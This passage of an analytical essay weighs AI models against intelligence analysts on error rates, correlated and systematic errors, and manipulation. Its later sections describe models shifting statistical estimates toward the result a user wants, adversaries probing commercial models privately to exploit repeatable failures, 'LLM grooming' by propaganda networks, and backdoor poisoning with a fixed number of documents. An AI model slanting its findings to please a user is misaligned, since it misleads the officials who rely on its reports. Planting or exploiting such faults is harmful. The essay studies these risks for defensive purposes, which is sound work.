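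However, these tournaments mostly cover events a few months away. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists several kinds of question that AI forecasters have not yet been shown to answer well, including long-range forecasts and conditional ones (if a government falls, will its army split?). The Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found that models then did significantly worse on them. Experts there expected gradual improvement but still thought superforecasters were better.

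Intelligence reports contain many conditional judgments, because officials want to know what would follow from their own decisions. Mandel and Barnes left these judgments out of their Canadian study, so there is no good human baseline for them.

### Tests closer to analysts' work

Much of an analyst's day goes on extracting facts from documents. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested this on 350 reports about hacking groups, with an average length of 3,009 words. They asked models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral to name the group responsible, the start date of its campaign, the software vulnerabilities it had exploited and its method of attack. The results below are for models that received no worked examples:

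| Item | Share of correct items the model found | Share of the model's answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking group | 87–89% | 87–89% |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 72–77% | 72–77% |
| Vulnerabilities | 87–90% | 67–72% |
| Method of attack | 74–83% | 53–68% |

Earlier tests produced better results because they used single sentences or short paragraphs. Whole reports mention other groups and other attacks, and the models confused these with the ones they were supposed to identify. Giving the models examples or extra training often made their results worse.

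Missing at least 10 per cent of the vulnerabilities is a poor result if a company relies on the list to decide what to repair. But Mezzi and colleagues compared the models with a hand-checked answer key, not with analysts reading the same reports, so they judged the models unreliable by the standard of a perfect reader. An analyst might miss 5 per cent of the vulnerabilities, or 20 per cent. One way to find out is to have an analyst read a random 50 of the reports, which would take about ten hours at 250 words a minute. The models date from 2024, so anyone repeating the test should also use newer ones.

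The researchers repeated each request ten times with identical wording. When the models worked from a report, the estimated ranges for their average scores were at most 2 points wide. That is a small range, although the researchers call it inconsistent. It may also hide a larger problem, because a model can make the same number of errors each time but on different reports. Since the wording never changed, the test doesn't show whether a model's conclusions shift with the framing of a question.

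GPT-4o, the only model whose confidence could be measured, had an average gap of 13 to 28 points between its confidence and its accuracy on document extraction. The typical gap for the Canadian analysts was about 13 points, but they were making forecasts, and their gap was calculated with a measure that gives large gaps more weight.

A more recent study, *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), does have a human baseline. The researchers entered ChatGPT Codex 5.2 in a statistics contest from 2016. Contestants had to write one program to estimate the effect of a treatment in each of 7,700 simulated datasets, for which the organisers knew the right answers. Nine entries came from teams of PhD-level statisticians, who had seen only a description of the data. The researchers gave the model the same instructions 20 times. The contestants' code had never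 been made public, which reduces the chance that the model had learnt the answers in training.

Of the model's 20 programs, three did not run. Eight used an existing software package, and their average errors were close to those of middle-ranking human entries. The other nine built a statistical method from scratch, and five of them produced wildly wrong estimates. Two of those five had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations, in a field where an effect of 0.8 counts as large. All of the working programs did worse than the best human entries. For nearly all of them, the 95 per cent ranges contained the right answer less than 95 per cent of the time. Many human entries had the same fault to a lesser degree.

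The typical errors of the human entries had a standard deviation of 0.029, compared with about 58 billion for the model's. Two disastrous programs account for nearly all of the model's figure, which falls to 709 without them, so a count of its programs is more informative. Eight were respectable, four were mediocre and eight were useless.

An agency would notice a program that doesn't run or that reports an effect of 100 billion standard deviations. But after discarding the eight useless programs, it would still have a one in three chance of picking a mediocre one, and it might not be able to tell from the output. An average doesn't show this variation, so an agency should run a model many times on each case and report the spread of its errors and its worst results alongside the average.

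Better instructions might have produced better programs, but Perrett and colleagues reply that writing them takes expertise, so the credit would belong to the person. This is a fair reply if the question is whether the model can replace a statistician, but less convincing if the question is whether a statistician should use it, because a statistician already has the expertise. The test also covers only one model and one problem. The statisticians had chosen to enter the contest, so they were probably better at this problem than most people who analyse data for a living.

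### People with and without a model

The CIA plans to give its analysts AI assistants, so it also needs to know whether analysts do better with a model than without one. Researchers call these comparisons human uplift studies and usually assign people at random to work with or without the model.

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports an experiment that compared a group using AI with a group working without it. On a task about understanding documents, the AI group scored 17 per cent higher for quality and improved its completion time by 34 per cent. On a data analysis task, its quality was 12 per cent lower and it saved no significant amount of time. An agency's decision to adopt or ban the tool could therefore depend on which task it tested.

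*Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence* (Kruus, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary uplift study on a subject closer to intelligence work. The paper considers models that can combine satellite images, phone locations, social media posts and written documents to answer strategic questions. But uplift is the difference a model makes to the people using it, so it doesn't provide the separate error rates for model and analyst that premise 3 requires.

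In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run these studies and found methodological difficulties at every stage. They describe remedies including shared libraries of standard tasks and systems for tracking versions. Agencies would need both, since otherwise each office would invent its own test and nobody could tell whether last year's result applied to this year's model.

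### Analysts and models on the same questions

No published study seems to have tested working intelligence analysts and current models on the same intelligence questions. Agencies may have run such tests in secret. But the US Air Force unit writing for Air University still considers it an open question how to verify that a model meets the official tradecraft standards, which suggests that at least some users have no established test.

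Premise 3 is therefore unproven for intelligence analysis, so an agency can't yet justify handing an analytic task to a model by pointing to a measured error rate. But critics who assume that models are worse than analysts have no more evidence than enthusiasts who assume the opposite.

Indirect comparisons suggest that AI systems may be about as good as analysts, which is a good reason to test the two directly but a poor substitute for doing so. The Canadian analysts scored about as well as the best teams of volunteers in the US forecasting tournament, and the best AI systems now score about as well as superforecasters. But the analysts answered different questions from the volunteers, and the newest models answered different questions from the superforecasters. The tournaments also test what a system can do with public information, whereas an analyst may be working from a few intercepted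 calls and an informant who might be lying.

A direct test would have to use new forecasts, because current models have probably read about the events that analysts were forecasting ten or twenty years ago. Whenever an analyst wrote a forecast, a model could make its own from the same file on the same day, and the agency would score both once the outcome was clear. The Canadian unit's 15 analysts produced about 220 usable forecasts a year, so collecting the 720 needed to tell a 6 per cent error rate from a 10 per cent one would take more than three years, and by then the model would be obsolete. Comparing Brier scores might require fewer forecasts, because a Brier score uses more information than a count of right and wrong answers. A large agency, or several small ones sharing their results, could finish the test within months.

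## Whether model errors are more correlated than human errors

Even if a direct test showed that a model makes no more errors than analysts do, premise 4 (that equal error rates mean equal harm) could still be false. One objection concerns error correlation, the degree to which two judges err on the same cases and in the same direction. If every analyst in an agency consults the same model, they may all make the same mistake, whereas people working separately would make different ones.

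### Why correlation matters at equal error rates

Suppose 100 analysts answer the same question, and each is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that 20 or more are wrong at once is about one in ten million. If they all rely on one source, all 100 are wrong 5 per cent of the time. On average, five analysts are wrong in either case. But an official who follows the majority is practically never wrong if the errors are independent, and does no better than asking one analyst if they share a source.

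Correlation matters less when nobody combines or compares the answers. If the 100 analysts write about 100 different countries, a shared fault might produce 100 wrong reports on one day in twenty, while independent errors would produce about five every day. The total is the same. Getting all 100 at once could do extra damage by overwhelming the reviewers, although one shared fault is probably easier to fix than a hundred separate ones.

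For numerical judgments such as probabilities, statisticians measure correlation with a number $\rho$, which is 0 when two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. If $n$ judges have errors of the same variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair correlates at $\rho$, the error of their average has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}{n}$$

Independent judges would give $\sigma^2/n$, so the group is worth only

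$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Some examples:

| Correlation | 3 judges are worth | 10 judges are worth | 100 judges are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

If judges' errors have an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$, a group of any size is equivalent to at most $1/\rho$ independent judges. Even a modest correlation of 0.3 makes a hundred analysts little better than three independent ones, so the objection that model errors are more correlated than human errors can't assume that a large group of analysts contains many independent opinions.

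### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. They took the questions that two models had both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, this happened 60 per cent of the time. Each question there has three wrong answers, so random choice among them would have produced 33 per cent agreement. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the models agreed 42 per cent of the time. This is the stronger result because most of those questions have nine wrong answers, and random choice would have produced only about 13 per cent agreement.

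Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more often, even across companies. Based on the Helm results, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on about 74 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. One model from Google and another from a company called Writer agreed on 99.9 per cent of such questions, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. An agency that used both as a precaution might have gained little from the second model.

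These figures show that the models don't choose wrong answers at random, but people don't either, because test writers deliberately include tempting ones. If three quarters of the people who get a Helm question wrong choose the same wrong answer, and the rest split evenly between the other two, a random pair of them will agree 59 per cent of the time even if they share nothing but the question. The study had no human test-takers, so it can't show whether people would have agreed less.

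*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 questions, and all 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. On one question they all gave the same wrong answer, and on each of six others all but one did. The paper attributes some of this agreement to flaws in the test, so some of the shared errors aren't really errors.

A more careful measure comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement one would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

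$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

For example, two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time on four-option questions should agree on about 81 per cent of them. If they agree on 90 per cent instead, $\kappa$ is 0.46. The published version of $\kappa$ uses the probability that each model gives to each option, not just its first choice. Goel and colleagues calculated $\kappa$ for 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

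Shared mistakes also make one model a poor check on another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model right 71 per cent of the time and a large Llama model right 67 per cent of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model was right 41 per cent of the time and the Llama model 51 per cent.

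Neither study measured how similar people's mistakes are, but Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Wenger and Kenett in which models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. This supports the objection, but creative tasks have no wrong answers, so the experiment didn't measure errors. Answers can also be similar because they are correct, as when two analysts both correctly identify a tank.

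### A correlation of 0.77 between three models

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compares models with people on forecasting, which is closer to analysts' work. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events that Metaculus users had already forecast and whose outcomes were known. Each model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The error correlations for the three pairs of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, a mean of 0.77. The mean was 0.78 when the study excluded the 27 per cent of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

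Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for the correlation between human forecasters' errors, and describes the three models as "a single oracle with noise". This comparison is unsound because all forecasters' errors on a question contain the same outcome, which alone makes them correlate. Otherwise, it would be the best evidence for the objection.

Take two people who know nothing about a set of events, half of which will happen. Each states a probability of 50 per cent plus some random noise, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and their noise is unrelated. The noise has a variance of $0.2^2 = 0.04$, and the outcome, which both errors include, has a variance of 0.25. Their errors therefore correlate at

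$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.04} = 0.86$$

By this measure, two people guessing separately are closer to being a single oracle than the three models are. Better forecasters' errors also correlate when they work separately. If two people give events that happen a 70 per cent chance on average and events that don't a 30 per cent chance, with the same amount of unrelated noise, their errors correlate at 0.69. Two people who correctly give every coin toss a 50 per cent chance have perfectly correlated errors.

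A better test is how far the models' forecasts differ from each other, because subtracting one model's error from another's cancels out the outcome. This can be calculated from Spiro's published scores. The difference between two models' forecasts had a standard deviation of 24 to 29 points, depending on the pair, compared with 28 points for the two people who knew nothing.

The same scores imply that averaging the three models' forecasts would have given a Brier score of about 0.150, better than any of their individual scores (0.161, 0.182 and 0.183). Spiro says that three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.3 independent ones, but the formula above gives 1.18, and 1.3 is the limit for an unlimited number of models. Both figures imply a small gain from averaging.

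All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 points on average, and averaging their forecasts cannot remove that shared bias. The models may also have drawn on the same source. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that forecasts from prediction sites can end up in training data. If all three models were trained on Metaculus users' forecasts, they would agree more than they would on a fresh question from an agency's files.

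### The human figure

Spiro takes the human range of 0.1 to 0.3 from a 2014 paper by Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick. In *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), apparently an early draft of that paper, they analysed laboratory participants' estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances and prices, and professional economists' forecasts of US economic indicators. Neither dataset consists of probabilities for yes-or-no events, so a correlation calculated from them wouldn't be comparable with Spiro's.

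The draft's results also suggest that people's errors correlate at well over 0.3. In the laboratory, averaging everyone's answers gave an error 37 per cent smaller than the average participant's. For the economists, the reduction was 21 per cent. With many judges, averaging multiplies the typical error by about $\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. These reductions therefore imply correlations of roughly 0.4 for the participants and 0.6 for the economists. This rough calculation assumes normally distributed errors of similar size and counts a shared bias as correlation, but it would have to be badly wrong for the economists' correlation to be as low as 0.3.

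Spiro's own data provide another check. The Metaculus community's combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.084 on the 568 questions, and at least 20 people had forecast each one. If 20 people's errors correlate at 0.3, averaging reduces their Brier score to about a third of what they score individually. The individual users would then have averaged 0.25, no better than always answering 50 per cent. At a correlation of 0.1, they would have averaged 0.58, which takes some effort. Metaculus users are surely better than this, so their errors must correlate more strongly. If they averaged 0.15 individually, the correlation would be about 0.54, and if they averaged 0.12, about 0.68. (These figures are approximate, because the community forecast is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.)

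The human figure on Spiro's measure is therefore probably below the models' 0.77, but by much less than the three- to fivefold difference the paper reports. To settle the matter, a researcher would have to calculate the error correlation from individual people's forecasts of the same events. Suitable data exist in medicine. In *Are two (inexperienced) heads better than one (experienced) head?*, junior and senior doctors independently estimated the chance of survival for the same 269 intensive care admissions. A researcher could also calculate the correlation for any intelligence unit that has several analysts answer the same questions.

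### Why analysts make the same mistakes

 

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) presents a mathematical model in which agreement between judges depends on the number of clues, how strongly the clues are correlated, how the judges weigh them and how reliable the judges are. The correlation between clues was the most important factor. If troop movements, fuel deliveries and cancelled leave usually occur at the same time, two analysts will reach similar conclusions even if one relies on the troops and the other on the fuel, and both will be misled when those clues are misleading.

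Analysts also share training and methods, and they draft the most important documents together. Agencies negotiate the wording of a National Intelligence Estimate and record a dissent if they can't agree. Negotiation can correct errors, but it can also spread them. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, an experiment with nearly 2,000 participants, social influence sometimes led people to follow one another, which made the crowd less accurate.

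The best-known case is the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, in which US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants for making more. Almost all the agencies' information about the mobile plants came from one man, an Iraqi defector in Germany codenamed Curveball. German intelligence questioned him and passed on his accounts, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports based on them. Investigators found no such plants after the 2003 invasion, and in 2011 he publicly admitted that he had made the story up.

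The hundred reports were worth no more as evidence than one unreliable source. The estimate cited three other sources on the mobile plants, one of whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified as a fabricator. No agency recorded a dissent from the judgment on biological weapons, and they had little basis for one because they all had the same reports and less than three weeks to write the estimate. If ten agencies' errors correlate at 0.9, together they provide only as much information as 1.1 independent agencies.

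The agencies' errors on nuclear weapons were less uniform. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department, which had its own centrifuge experts, doubted that Iraq had bought its aluminium tubes to make centrifuges. These dissents didn't change the main judgment, but a careful reader could see that the agencies disagreed.

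Curveball shows that human errors can be almost perfectly correlated on a question that matters enormously, but not how often this happens.

Human experts who share data can also make correlated errors. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) examined forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases in the United States that separate research teams had made with their own statistical models. The models' errors had an average correlation of about 0.60, and when Dudley and Eisenberg sorted the models into three groups, the correlation within groups was 0.82. They attribute this largely to shared data and similar methods. For COVID-19 deaths, a combined forecast from 28 models was only about 1 per cent more accurate than the best single model. Some of the correlation arises because all the forecasts are compared with the same outcome, so 0.60 does not measure shared mistakes alone, but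 it is much closer to Spiro's figure for language models than to the 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

### Whether mixing models helps

An agency worried about correlated errors could use several models. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, using 15 fairly small models and questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. Thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent answers, and averaging them typically reduced the model's error by only 1.7 per cent. Thirty from different models were worth 1.65 independent answers.

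The shared-outcome problem explains part of this correlation. All the models pulled their estimates towards about a million, so they all guessed too low when the true number was very large. But after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend, the models' average errors on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Letting copies of a model debate for three rounds reduced their disagreement by 93 per cent but left their shared error unchanged.

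Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 per cent compared with using each model on its own. However, no mixture, of the 4,928 tested, was significantly better than a team made up only of its most accurate model.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, had better results with larger models. They had five models forecast 113 events, then tried every way of allocating five forecasts among them, with at most three from any one model. The best combination used two forecasts from a model specially trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. On a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, while leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was the third most accurate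 model on its own, but its forecasts differed more from the others'.

The reason is an exact result about averages. If $B$ forecasters give probabilities $p_b$ for an event with outcome $y$, and $\bar p$ is their average, then

$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b (p_b - y)^2 - \frac{1}{B}\sum_b (p_b - \bar p)^2$$

The squared error of the average forecast equals the forecasters' average squared error minus a term for how much they disagree. Adding a model therefore helps if it increases the disagreement term more than the average error. The disagreement term is also a better measure of diversity than Spiro's correlation, because it can be calculated without knowing the outcome.

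Aitchison and colleagues work for a company that builds AI forecasting systems, and they used the same 113 questions to choose the best of 101 teams and to score it. They report no margins of error, so the gains might shrink or disappear on new questions. Still, the two studies are compatible if mixing models helps only when the added models are nearly as accurate as the best one. The summer Metaculus contest also fits this explanation. The ten best bots combined roughly matched the professionals, while all 274 bots combined did much worse.

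An agency choosing a second model should therefore test it on the agency's own past questions, measuring how often it disagrees with the first model and how accurate it is when the two disagree. Buying from a different company is not enough, because models from different companies can be nearly identical, as with those from Google and Writer.

### When many analysts consult one model

Most agencies will probably give many analysts the same model, and what happens then depends on how much weight the analysts give it. Suppose the model's errors are as large as a typical analyst's and unrelated to them. Each analyst combines the model's answer with their own, and the agency averages the answers of 100 analysts. The table gives the expected squared error, counting one analyst without a model as 1:

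| Weight on the model | One analyst | Average of 100 independent analysts | Average of 100 analysts whose own errors correlate at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Anywhere between the extremes, each analyst does better with the model than without it. But if the analysts were independent to begin with, the group does worse, because the model's errors appear in everyone's answers and don't average out. An agency that tested analysts one at a time would miss the group's decline.

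If the analysts' errors already correlate at 0.4, the model improves the group's estimates by adding an outside opinion, as long as the analysts don't rely on it too heavily. Mannes and colleagues review research on advice in which people typically moved about 30 per cent of the way towards another person's estimate, which would be close to ideal here. Analysts who are short of time may move much further towards a model's estimate.

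The assumption that the model's errors are unrelated to the analysts' is optimistic. Spiro compared average bias across five subject areas and found that the models overestimated the chance of events in much the same areas as Metaculus users had before ChatGPT existed ($r = 0.87$). With only five areas, the correlation could be a coincidence, but shared biases are plausible because models learn from what people write. A model that shares its users' biases is less useful as an outside opinion.

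Spiro also looked for signs that models had already influenced Metaculus users, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The users' forecasts moved no further towards the models' forecasts than their general movement towards the truth would explain. But the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. Metaculus users are also skilled forecasters who compete on accuracy, so they have less reason to accept a model's answer than an analyst with a deadline does.

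Correlated errors can also mean that nobody reads an important item. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of the applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3 per cent if the employers had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and human recruiters would have rejected many of them too. But the CIA plans to have AI sort its incoming material, and if 20 offices use similar models, they may all rank the same important message near the bottom.

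An easy precaution is to have analysts write down their own estimates before they consult the model. The agency can then average the independent estimates and include the model's as one more. It would also learn how strongly its analysts' errors correlate with each other and with the model's, which nobody seems to have measured for intelligence work.

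## Whether model errors are more systematic and easier to exploit

Having analysts write down their own estimates before they see a model's gives an agency some protection against copying the model's errors. It does less to answer a second objection to premise 4, that a model may get the same kind of case wrong every time and an adversary can find out which kind.

### Systematic errors and correlated errors

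An error is systematic if the same kind of case goes wrong each time, and correlated if different judges go wrong together. Suppose one analyst in an office of ten always reads a manifest's gross weight as its net weight. The error is systematic but not correlated, because the other nine read the right column. If all ten misread a digit in one smudged photograph, their errors are correlated but not systematic, because the next photograph is clear. An error can also be both, as when Curveball's fabrications misled one agency after another on the same subject.

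A model can make systematic errors without being biased overall. For example, if it overcounts tanks in snow and undercounts them in sand, its counts may still be right on average.

Researchers can see how much of a model's error is systematic by asking it the same question many times. If its estimates of the size of a 1,000-soldier garrison average 800, with a standard deviation of 100, its mean squared error is $200^2 + 100^2 = 50{,}000$. The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Averaging many answers removes the variance but leaves the squared bias, which is four fifths of the total.

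Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split models' errors into bias, which is consistent, and variance, which is random. They tested models on science questions, coding tasks and safety tests, usually with at least 30 answers per question. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models' errors became more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more random on the hardest ones. The random errors are evidence against the objection that models' mistakes are more systematic and so easier to exploit, because an adversary can't rely on an error that may not recur.

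However, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) disputes the measure. If a model gives one definite answer each time, the share of error that counts as variance is roughly

$$\frac{1-p_m}{1-p_c}$$

where $p_m$ is the share of runs that give the most common answer and $p_c$ is the share that give the correct one. Whenever the most common answer is correct, all of the error counts as variance, however rarely the model deviates from it. The measure can also make a dangerous fault look random. A model that gives the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, the right one 30 per cent and others 10 per cent has a variance share of 57 per cent. An adversary who wanted that wrong answer would be pleased with the odds.

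### When the user wants a particular answer

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested for one systematic error, a change in a model's analysis of data when the user mentions which result they would like.

They invented five years of prices for 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged. Prices at the merged hospitals rose by 8 per cent in cardiology, 10 per cent in maternity and 7 per cent in the emergency room, and did not rise in three other departments. The true average effect by the end was therefore 25/6, or about 4.17 per cent. A respectable but simpler analysis, which averages over the whole period after the merger, gives about 2 per cent because prices rose gradually.

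Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI analysed the data. One version of the request asked them to determine the effect of mergers on prices. In another, the user wanted to show that hospitals raised prices, and in a third, that they did not. Allen and Peterson ran each version 30 times per model (15 for Google's models, which cost more), then repeated the process with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for a total of 2,160 runs.

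Their measure of stability starts from a model's average estimate under the neutral request, $\mu_N$, and its average estimate when the user wanted no effect, $\mu_P$:

$$\text{compliance} = \frac{\mu_N - \mu_P}{\mu_N}$$

A model whose answer falls from 2 per cent with a neutral prompt to 0.5 per cent under pressure has a compliance of 0.75. Allen and Peterson calculated this for each department, averaged the results and reversed the sign, so that a higher score means a more stable model.

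The models that were most accurate under the neutral request were often the least stable. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects when the user wanted no effect, and requests to show a price rise tended to inflate the better models' estimates. The shifts persisted across repeated runs, so they were systematic. The shop data showed the same overall pattern.

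The stability measure may exaggerate the trade-off. Half of the departments had no price rise, so an accurate model's neutral estimates for them are close to zero. The measure divides by these estimates, which makes small changes look large. A shift from 0.2 per cent to −0.1 per cent gives a compliance of 1.5, twice that of the model in the example above, although the shift matters far less. But the best models' overall estimates also fell under pressure, as did their scores on a separate scale for method and accuracy, and neither result depends on this measure.

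One could also object that "use the attached dataset to show this" is practically an instruction, which the models obeyed. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful assistant could present the findings sympathetically without changing the numbers. For intelligence work they are surely right, since an official who asks for evidence that a regime is collapsing still needs to know if it isn't.

Political pressure on analysts works in a similar way. An analyst under pressure may give in to protect their career, or may refuse, record a dissent or complain to the ombuds. A model has no career to protect, but it doesn't file complaints, and a careless phrase from a junior user may be enough to change its assessment. An official could therefore get a slanted assessment without pressuring anyone who could later report it.

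Allen and Peterson tested no people, so they can't show that models give way to pressure more than analysts do. No published experiment seems to have measured how far analysts' conclusions move when officials want a particular result, although analysts' choices can change with the wording of a problem. People also disagree without any pressure. In one study Allen and Peterson cite, 29 research teams analysed the same data and reported odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93, where 1 means no effect.

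### Why a repeatable error helps an adversary

Suppose two models are each wrong about 5 per cent of ordinary cases. The first makes its errors at random. The second always fails on the same 5 per cent of kinds of case and never on the others. An adversary who can test 50 kinds of case in private has a chance of $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92 per cent, of finding at least one that fools the second model:

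| | Random errors | Repeatable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on ordinary cases | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that an untested deception works | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that a deception works after 50 private tests | 5% | about 92% |

Two models with the same error rate can do different amounts of harm. They would get the same score on the agency's own tests unless those tests included an opponent trying to fool the models.

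If an agency uses a commercial model, an adversary can easily buy access to the same model and ask it as many questions as they like without the agency knowing. The adversary can then make a real shipment or troop movement resemble a case that the model gets wrong. This testing is less informative if the agency has given its own copy different instructions or secret files.

Real models fall between the two in the table. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study of chatbots and Russian disinformation, asked each question several times. Three of the four chatbots gave a different verdict on a false claim in only 3 to 4 per cent of comparisons between repeated answers, while Google's Gemini did so in 17 per cent. Gemini supported the false claims in 13.5 per cent of its answers. If those answers had been scattered at random, two replies to the same question would have differed about 23 per cent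 of the time. So some questions probably misled Gemini more reliably than others, but its errors were far from perfectly predictable.

### Planting material for models to read

An adversary can also try to create errors by publishing material that models will train on or find in web searches. NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, reported that a Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda aims to influence chatbots rather than human readers (Axios, *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds*, 2025). *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) calls this "LLM grooming".

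How well this works is disputed. NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* objects that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions and mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In the paper's own test, only 21 of 416 answers (5 per cent) supported the false claims.

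Two tests also found that chatbots resist most but not all propaganda. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a study in which the think tank Demos questioned five models about 50 lurid claims from a fake Russian human rights organisation. The models rejected or debunked the claims in some way in 52 per cent of answers, but in 16.6 per cent they endorsed them, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked about three quarters of 30 false narratives from China, Iran and Russia.

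NPR also checked what a user would have found without a chatbot, which is the comparison that matters most for premise 4. Chatbots left false narratives unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did, although the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse. An analyst who searches the web instead of using a chatbot therefore sees more unchallenged propaganda, but presumably recognises much of it.

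*LLMs grooming or data voids?* found that chatbots cited the Pravda sites almost only in answer to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers conclude that the chatbots used these sites because they lacked better sources, and that most users are unlikely to see such answers. That conclusion is less reassuring for intelligence analysts, who often ask narrow questions about places that few journalists visit. A hostile state can also choose to publish on those subjects.

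State media can influence models even when nobody is targeting the models. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the answers in a single language, without labels, and chose the answer to the Chinese-language question as more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50 per cent. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mainly within their borders, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language where the press was less free.

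The result for the 37 countries is a correlation, and Waight and colleagues believe that the influence has so far been unintentional. They tested models from 2023 and 2024, but their co-author Messing has repeated the main tests on current models and found a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* shows the same pattern for GPT-5.5.

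An analyst who asks a model about a regime in that regime's own language, normally good practice, may get a more favourable answer every time. The problem may be worse in languages with little other text online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up as much as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur. State newspapers have the same slant, but their readers can see who published them, whereas a model may repeat the content without naming its source.

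Training a model on more text may not protect it from documents planted by an adversary. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of malicious documents needed to corrupt a model hardly changed across several model sizes, even though the largest model was trained on about 43 times as much text as the smallest. However, these documents created backdoors, which are hidden faults that a particular input triggers, and it may be harder to make a model state a false claim about the world as fact. The models were also probably much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

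### Israel's assumption in 1973

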